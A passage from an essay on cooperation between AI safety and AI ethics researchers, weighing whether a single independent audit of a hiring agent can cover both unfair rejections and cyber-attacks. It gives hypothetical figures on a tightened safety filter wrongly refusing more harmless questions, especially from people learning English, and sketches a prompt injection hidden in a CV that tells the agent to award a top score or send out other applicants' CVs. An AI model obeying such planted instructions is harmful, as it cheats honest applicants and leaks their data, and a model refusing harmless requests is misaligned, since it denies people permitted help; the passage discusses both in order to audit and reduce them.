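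Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas avoid this ranking by borrowing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people support the same measure without agreeing on the deeper reasons for it. For example, a frontier specialist and an ethics researcher could draft a whistleblower law that covers both dangerous test results and biased models without agreeing on which disclosure matters more.

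Sanders and Bannon, by contrast, both generally wanted to restrain AI companies but did not agree on measures, which gives a legislator much less to put into a bill.

Agreements without shared reasons tend to break down when money is short or the measure needs revising, because somebody then has to decide which purpose comes first, so they suit laws and standards better than budgets. Cooperation on particular problems, with each field keeping its own experts and money, looks like the best of the three options for now. It requires less of people who distrust each other, and both fields can continue if a joint project fails.

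### Could one independent audit serve both fields?

Independent audits are a useful test of this kind of cooperation because people in both fields want them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found substantial AI ethics work on auditing, especially for bias. Safety researchers more often write about risk assessments and safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

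Suppose the retail chain now uses a hiring agent that runs on the cyber-capable model, and a regulator orders one audit to cover both unfair rejections and cyber-attacks.

| | Unfair rejections | Cyber-attacks | Can the auditors share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independence** | No financial stake in the vendor or the chain | No financial stake in the developer | Yes, the same rules suit both |
| **What they test** | The product exactly as the chain uses it | The model with its safeguards off and good tools | No, they need separate tests |
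| **Records** | Applicants' groups, scores and outcomes | Internal test results and logs of what agents did | Partly, since the agent's logs are useful for both |
| **Timing** | Repeatedly, at each employer | Before release and after major changes | Only in part |
| **Publication** | Full results for each group | A summary, because details could help attackers | Yes, with a public report and a restricted annex |
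| **People consulted** | Applicants, recruiters and employment lawyers | Security specialists and likely targets | Rarely |

Sharing between the two fields works best for the rules about auditors and the records they can demand. For example, a hiring agent's logs might reveal a problem that each field would see only part of. Suppose an applicant hides an instruction in her CV telling the agent to give her the top score. A security specialist would recognise an attack, and a fairness auditor would notice the honest applicants who lost their places. The same check of the logs would also find a worse instruction, such as one telling the agent to send the attacker everyone else's CVs.

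The most basic conflict is over which version of the system to test. A capability evaluator switches the safeguards off, but a fairness auditor has to leave them on, because a filter that wrongly blocks some applicants' answers is part of how the product treats those applicants. If a developer offered only one version, one of the two audits would be nearly useless.

Fixing one problem can also worsen the other. Suppose the developer tightens the filter that stops the model from answering dangerous security questions. The share of harmless questions wrongly refused rises from 2 to 5 per cent for fluent writers of English and from 6 to 15 per cent for people still learning the language. If each group asks 10,000 harmless questions, the gap between them grows from 400 wrongful refusals to 1,000. The ratio stays at three to one, so whether the filter has become less fair depends on whether fairness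 is measured by the gap or the ratio.

Roytburg and Miller propose a shared benchmark that would require a model to both resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly. In this example, the benchmark would reveal the trade-off before release, when the developer could still look for a better filter, perhaps by training it on more questions from people learning English. If no better filter existed, someone would have to decide how many wrongful refusals to accept for each attack prevented.

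Privacy conflicts with work in both fields. A developer trying to catch attackers has to keep and examine people's conversations, and an auditor comparing groups needs to know users' sex or ethnicity. Many AI ethics researchers would be uneasy about both. One compromise is to let the auditor hold the sensitive records for a limited time and give the developer only totals, although this works less well for catching a single attacker.

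A developer could also misuse a joint audit in advertising, by describing a model as "independently audited" when it passed the security tests but ranked women below men. The auditors should therefore publish separate security and bias results and never combine them into one score, and the regulator should decide beforehand the consequences of failing either part.
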